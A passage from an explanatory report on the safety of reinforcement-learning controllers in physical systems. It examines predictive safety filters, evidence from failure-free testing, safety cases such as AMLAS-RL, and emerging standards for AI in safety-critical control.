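- The track limits applied to the front corners of the car, so its tail could slide over the edge without breaking a constraint.

In the human-driven lap that Tearle and colleagues show, the car stayed on the track even when the driver deliberately failed to steer or swerved towards the wall. The filter corrected the network many times in its first laps, when the network had learned only from the racing MPC's initial demonstration, but hardly at all a few training rounds later. These results show that a predictive filter can run fast enough for a car near its grip limit, and that a network can learn on the real car while the filter protects it. But Tearle and colleagues do not report how many laps they drove or how often the plan used slack. Han and colleagues' report of 3 collisions in 20 trials with real robots is less flattering but more informative.

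Experiments have since moved to full-size vehicles. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a learned filter that shares control with the driver of a car with a motor in each wheel. The tests took place on a closed course with plenty of open space for the car to slide. Computing the car's exact safe set was intractable, so the researchers compared their networks with a larger one trained on more data. Agreement with the larger network shows that the smaller ones learned efficiently, but they could all be wrong about the same state.

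The racing car in *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) learned by reinforcement learning on the vehicle itself. Its "safety filter" checks the car's heading rather than predicting where the car will go. It ends the attempt when the heading differs too much from that of the racing line, which gives other software time to intervene before the car hits a barrier. The permitted difference grows after each completed lap and shrinks each time the car leaves the track. Leaving the track is therefore an expected part of learning, and the method depends on a run-off area to make this harmless.

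Learned policies can perform very well on hardware without a model-based layer. Schoellig and colleagues give drone racing and four-legged walking as examples, but add that performance on a real system depends strongly on how well the training data cover its operating conditions.

### Where the protection came from

The cooling systems have run for months without a proof of safety. The race car's filter has a mostly complete proof, but its published record is much shorter. The table lists what limited the agent in each system and what is known about failures.

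| System | Main protection | Meaning of "safe" in practice | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Hand-written limits, automatic return to rules, operators | Reliable cooling within operators' limits | No counts |
| Commercial chiller plants | Hand-written limits, automatic return to rules, operators | Settings always within limits, sensor readings usually | Violations about as frequent as under the rules, no count of handovers |
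| House in Indiana | Power limits, the heat pump's own controller, low stakes | Acceptable comfort | Three reports of discomfort |
| Miniature race car | Predictive filter with soft constraints | On the track at every step | None in the laps shown, no total |

If the agent fails in the chiller plants or the data centres, an older controller can take over, and the water warms slowly enough for that controller to correct the problem. With a fast car near the edge of the track, however, it may be too late for any controller to prevent a crash by the time a monitor detects the violation.

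Industrial use extends beyond these sites. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists a gas-turbine controller that the Dubai utility DEWA developed with Siemens Energy in 2019, and a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in northern Europe where agents took over the heating and cooling in 2020. Such deployments show that an operator trusted the system enough to use it, but judging its safety would also require knowing how often it broke its limits or had to be switched off.

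### Agents that have not yet taken control

Some results that appear to come from real plants come from simulations of them. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in the abstract of *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* that they validated their method on "a real-world data center cooling system", but their agents controlled a digital twin, a simulation calibrated with measurements from that data centre. In the simulation, the agents used up to 4.09% less energy than conventional rules and always kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27°C.

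The twin's prediction of total cooling power was off by 1.86% on average. Some of that error probably cancels when two controllers are compared in the same twin. But the agents saved energy mainly by blowing less air than the rule-based control did, and Zhang and colleagues note that data from routine operation cover few of the possible conditions. The twin may therefore be least accurate in the conditions the agents create. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds more generally that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

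The hotel agent of Ali and colleagues is closer to controlling real equipment. It runs on a small computer in the building and calculates valve positions for 104 cooling units from live measurements. However, it runs only in "shadow" mode, in which the software records the agent's choices while the existing controller operates the valves. This can reveal crashes, late answers and strange commands without risk, but it cannot show how the rooms would respond, because the agent's commands are never carried out.

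Ali and colleagues put what they call a safety envelope between the agent and the valves, and learning cannot change it. The envelope lets a valve move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes and requires the valve to hold its position between changes. These rules protect the valve from abrupt movements, but they do not limit the room temperature. The rate limit alone would let the agent close a fully open valve in 50 minutes, and the holding rule would only delay this.

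A separate rule determines when the agent may take control. An operator can approve it, or the software can do so after at least five hours in shadow mode if it predicts violations less than 40% of the time. The software withdraws control once the measured rate reaches 60%. These thresholds are very permissive, even if only comfort limits are violated. Ali and colleagues say they have not yet established how the agent would affect comfort or energy use in a real building.

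## What evidence does a claim of safety need?

The hotel software can give its agent control once the predicted rate of violations is low enough. This threshold checks only the overall result. It doesn't show whether the limits cover the real dangers, or what would happen if a computation finished late. The claim that an agent is safe because an MPC is beneath it has six parts, which need different kinds of evidence.

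| Part of the claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| The constraints cover the hazards | Hazard analysis, records of accidents and near misses |
| The proof fits the controller as implemented | Comparison of each premise with the code, code verification, independent checks of the plans |
| Every parameter the agent can reach, and every change between parameters, meets its conditions | Proof for the whole permitted range, or a check before each change |
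| The model covers the plant | Measurements across the operating range, especially near the limits, and continued monitoring |
| The solver answers in time | An execution-time certificate, or timing on the real computer with the slowest parameters |
| The fallback works | Fault injection and hardware tests |

The claim holds only if all six parts do. If an engineer thinks each part has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 6%, by Boole's inequality. Strong evidence for one part can't make up for a gap in another. For example, a million more laps of an empty track wouldn't test how the system behaves around pedestrians.

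A correct proof may not describe the software. Suppose a programmer enters the braking car's stopping distance as $v^2/20$ instead of $v^2/10$, and the car is travelling at 10 m/s, 9 metres from a wall. After one second of full braking, the car is 1.5 metres from the wall and moving at 5 m/s. The software calculates that the car needs 1.25 metres to stop and accepts the plan, but the car needs 2.5 metres and hits the wall. A separate program that simulates the stop at the end of each plan would catch this mistake on the first run.

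A safety proof may also fail to hold for the real system between time steps, because an MPC usually checks its constraints only at the planned steps. An object that starts exactly at its limit, moving outwards at 1 m/s and braking at 4 m/s², goes 12.5 centimetres over the limit and is back at it after half a second. If the steps are half a second apart, the object satisfies the constraint at both of them.

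Testing parameter settings one at a time soon becomes impractical. Seven weights with ten possible values each give ten million settings and about 100 trillion changes from one setting to another. Engineers therefore need a proof that covers the whole range, software that checks each change before making it, or a list of allowed settings short enough to test completely.

Engineers test a fallback by fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose. They can stop the solver, freeze a sensor reading or send the MPC a parameter outside its permitted range, and check whether the plant still reaches a safe state. The faults should come at the worst moments, such as at full speed just before a bend. The delay tests by Han and colleagues were a simple form of fault injection and showed how heavily the robots depended on timely control inputs.

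Monitoring after deployment can reveal that an assumption no longer holds. The software can record the error in each prediction, how much slack the plan used, how long the solver took and when the fallback took over. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical accident without such records, in which a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a person and nobody can establish whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure.

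### How much failure-free testing shows

If a controller fails with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the others, the probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A clean record makes any $p$ implausible for which this probability is below 5%. The largest value that remains plausible satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. This is a 95% upper confidence limit. It is 3% after 100 clean trials and 0.3% after 1,000. An engineer who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely arrives at almost the same numbers.

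For a plant that runs continuously, $T$ failure-free hours give an upper limit of $3/T$ failures per hour. Showing that a controller fails less than once in a million hours therefore takes about three million failure-free hours. That is 342 years with one plant, or about four months with a thousand. If one failure occurs during the test, the required total rises to about 4.7 million hours. The lowest failure rate that IEC's standard sets as a target is one dangerous failure per billion hours. To show that a controller meets it, a thousand plants would have to run for 342 years without a failure.

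The trials also have to be independent. In a simulator without randomness, a frozen agent repeats the same run whenever it starts from the same point, so a thousand such runs count as one trial.

The tests must also resemble real operation. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unaltered edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, calls this a key assumption of statistical evaluation. It recommends including rare but serious events in the tests more often than they occur in practice. If 1% of a car's trips are on ice, 3,000 ordinary trips include only about 30 icy ones. Even if the car completes all of these without a failure, it could still fail on up to about 10% of icy trips. A further 3,000 trips on ice without a failure would lower that limit to 0.1%.

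New operating conditions weaken the evidence quickly. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. If 1% of later operation takes place in conditions the tests never covered, the limit rises to about 1.1%, because the controller might fail every time in those conditions.

Retraining does more damage to the evidence from trials because it replaces the agent that engineers tested. The old trials remain relevant only if the new agent behaves like the old one, and nobody can tell whether it does from the network's coefficients. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition warns that continued learning undermines verification as the agent's behaviour moves away from the tested behaviour. A proof of inheritance remains valid after retraining, as long as its assumptions about the plant and the software still hold.

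### Building a safety case

Engineers combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case. The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case for the steering agent might claim that the car stays within one metre of the line on a particular dry track below a particular speed. Engineers would divide this claim into the six parts, link each part to its evidence, and list the assumptions, such as the disturbance bound, with the reasons for believing them.

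AMLAS describes how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component while engineers develop it. The process has six stages: defining the component's role in the system's safety, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. If verification reveals a problem, the engineers may have to return to the data, the training or even the requirements.

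*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts this process to reinforcement learning under the name AMLAS-RL. A learning agent generates its own data, so the data stage produces three plans instead of fixed datasets. The first covers training, and the second covers the developers' own tests. An independent team writes the third, for verification, and the developers don't see it during development. After deployment, the software logs whole sequences of states, because a single action rarely explains a failure.

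Safety requirements for an agent also depend on how much of the system it controls. In AMLAS-RL's worked example, the agent drives a simulated delivery vehicle on its own, so its requirements are the same as the vehicle's. An agent that only chooses MPC weights would need the vehicle's requirements translated into requirements on that choice, for instance that it never selects a weight set outside the catalogue and never changes sets twice within 1.6 seconds.

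The delivery vehicle must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. After the developers tested it, the verification team ran 500 trials with random starting positions and 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

| | Requirement | Developers' test | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
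| Steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues count the developers' test as passed, but it is weak evidence. With 1,000 trials, the success rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and an agent with a true success rate of 59% would pass about a quarter of the time. The average time in unsafe zones is also the wrong measure for a limit on each mission. If a fifth of the missions spent 60 steps there and the rest spent 5, the average would be only 16.

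The independent tests were useful because they covered situations where the agent was likely to struggle. Starting near the obstacle increased the average time in unsafe zones by half. The lower success rate could be due to chance, since the margin of error for 250 trials is about six points. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle didn't meet the requirements in this situation and advise returning to the three plans.

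The verification team also used 5,000 further trials to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle, which they analysed with model-checking software. The results were close to those from random starts, as expected, because the model was built from ordinary trials. But the states for success and collision are swapped in the paper's printed formulas, which therefore require a collision in at least 60% of missions and success in at most 10%. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a misprint. If the same mistake were made in the software, a formal check would verify the wrong property without any warning.

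### What guidance asks of learning components

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 gives an example scheme for classifying AI by its role. Usage level A covers AI inside a safety function, and level B covers AI that engineers use only to develop one. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, the AI is segregated so that it cannot affect the safety function.

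Under this scheme, an agent that can lower an MPC's slack penalties would be at level A if the MPC is supposed to provide the safety. An agent behind a fixed safety filter would normally be at level C, because its proposals determine how often the filter intervenes. The level matters because the scheme permits learning during operation only at level D.

A separate scale classifies technology by how well engineers can verify it. Existing functional-safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for class III when the report appeared. The software libraries beneath a neural network may belong to class I, but deep-learning models are more likely to be in class II or III. A network behind a filter must therefore still meet its own requirements, and the scheme provides no way for a class III network to qualify at level C.

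TR 5469 only gives information, but its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says that existing general standards for functional safety don't fully cover AI in safety-critical systems. The scope of Part 1 of TS 22440 includes using conventional safety functions to protect a system that uses AI, which fits a filter or an MPC around an agent. TS 22440 was still in development in 2026, and the comment period for the committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April.

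For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim that there is no unreasonable risk. It focuses on machine learning in general rather than particular methods. Engineers use it with ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers dangers from limited performance even without a fault. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), they should first decide which parts of a system ISO 26262 still covers and which need the AI guidance. In weights-varying MPC, the solver would probably fall under ISO 26262 and the agent's network under the AI guidance.

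*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that the process in ISO/PAS 8800 begins with a safety argument and safety requirements, before data management and model development. The requirements should account for the range of possible inputs and any shortcomings that appear in operation. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, and ISO/IEC/ITU (2026) list two February 2026 proposals for separate parts on definitions and general requirements.

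In aviation, the rules for reinforcement learning are at an earlier stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA extended its technical guidance to reinforcement learning only in June 2026, in a draft for consultation.

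In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask, among other things, what the system should not be used for, whether the validation covers abnormal and borderline conditions, and how the operator would notice declining performance. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the AI, so an agent that adjusts cabin temperature within hard limits would need much less evidence than one that steers an aircraft.

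Ståhl and Romani report that EU legislation in May 2026 removed machinery and its AI safety components from the directly applicable high-risk rules of the AI Act. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't replace legal protections.

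### Can the agent go unverified?

In run-time assurance, most of the evidence for certification comes from verifying a simple protective layer instead of the complex component. ASTM F3269, a 2021 standard practice for aircraft, describes a monitor that watches a complex function and switches to a recovery function when the aircraft approaches a safety limit. Engineers verify the monitor and the recovery function by conventional means. A predictive safety filter uses the same idea, but its solver is much harder to verify than a simple switch.

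*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) makes this argument for cars. It proposes a verifiable monitor that detects when an AI component fails without warning and brings the car to a safe state. The safety case can then rely on the monitor even though nobody has verified the AI. EASA applies similar reasoning in aviation, where an AI tool that an organisation uses in its work may need no qualification if someone independently verifies all of the tool's output.

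The argument is sound if the layer never fails, however often the agent needs correcting. But a real filter has some chance of failing, and the agent then affects the risk. Let $d$ be the number of corrections per hour and $q$ the probability that a correction fails. The rate of dangerous failures is

$$\lambda=d\,q .$$

Suppose the filter fails once in 100,000 corrections. It then fails about once every 100,000 hours if the agent needs one correction per hour, but about once every three hours if the agent needs ten per second. Failures at successive steps are unlikely to be independent, so the second figure is only a rough guide, but the comparison explains why TR 5469 treats a change in the demand on a safety system as an effect on safety.

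The agent can also raise $q$ by driving the plant into states where the filter's model is poor, so a value measured with an agent that avoids those states may not apply to one that visits them. Frequent corrections can also make the agent less useful. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition warns that overly simple limits can make an AI component behave like the limiter itself, which defeats the purpose of using AI.

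Engineers can limit the demand rate instead of predicting it. A counter could disconnect the agent for the rest of the hour after ten corrections and let a conventional controller take over. Then $d$ is at most 10 for any agent, and with the same $q$ the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 hours. Engineers can also keep the plant within the region where they have measured the model's errors, which limits the agent's influence on $q$. With both restrictions in place, they can estimate the risk without understanding the network, but they also need to verify the counter, the conventional controller and the switch between the agent and that controller.

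### The tested catalogue, part by part

The table applies the six parts to the agent that selects one of 26 weight sets for a simulated van. The third part has two rows because the evidence for individual sets is much better than the evidence for switching between them.

| Part of the claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The constraints cover the hazards | Missing | No hazard analysis, and no MPC constraint for the edge of the road |
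| The proof fits the controller | Missing | No proof of recursive feasibility, and slack softens the constraints |
| Each weight set works on its own | Shown in simulation | Runs with constant weights, although some cluster centres may be untested |
| Every change between sets is safe | Assumed | A 1.6-second wait between choices, without a systematic test of the 650 changes |
| The model covers the plant | Assumed | No stated bound on the model's error, and no test on the real van |
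| The solver answers in time | Missing | No solve times for the 26 sets |
| The fallback works | Missing | Slack helps the solver find a plan, but there is no separate backup controller |

Zarrouki and colleagues wrote a research paper, not a safety case, so such gaps are normal. But their claim that even an untrained agent guarantees safety would need far more testing to support it. One 110-second run without violations puts an upper limit of about 98 per hour on the failure rate. If the agent's roughly 28 days of simulated training had also been free of violations, the limit would fall to about one failure per 220 hours. That limit would still apply only to the simulator, and to a policy that kept changing during training.

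Engineers could close some of the gaps quickly because the catalogue is finite. They could time the solver with all 26 sets on the van's own computer and simulate each of the 650 changes at 100 points on the track for ten seconds. The simulations would cover about 180 hours of driving but take less than an hour to run at the speed of the original training. These tests would still miss failures that build up over several changes, like the object that moved further away each time its controller alternated. To cover those, engineers could run long simulations in which an adversarial agent searches for the worst sequence, or prove that the van recovers sufficiently between changes.

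Closing the other gaps would require a different controller or a real vehicle. Hard limits on the van's position would require a terminal set and a margin for model error, and measuring that error would require driving near the limits of grip. Changing the model would also require new evidence, since Zarrouki and colleagues acknowledge that new model parameters require new weights. If engineers updated the model for a heavily loaded van, they would have to rebuild the catalogue, retrain the agent and repeat the tests.
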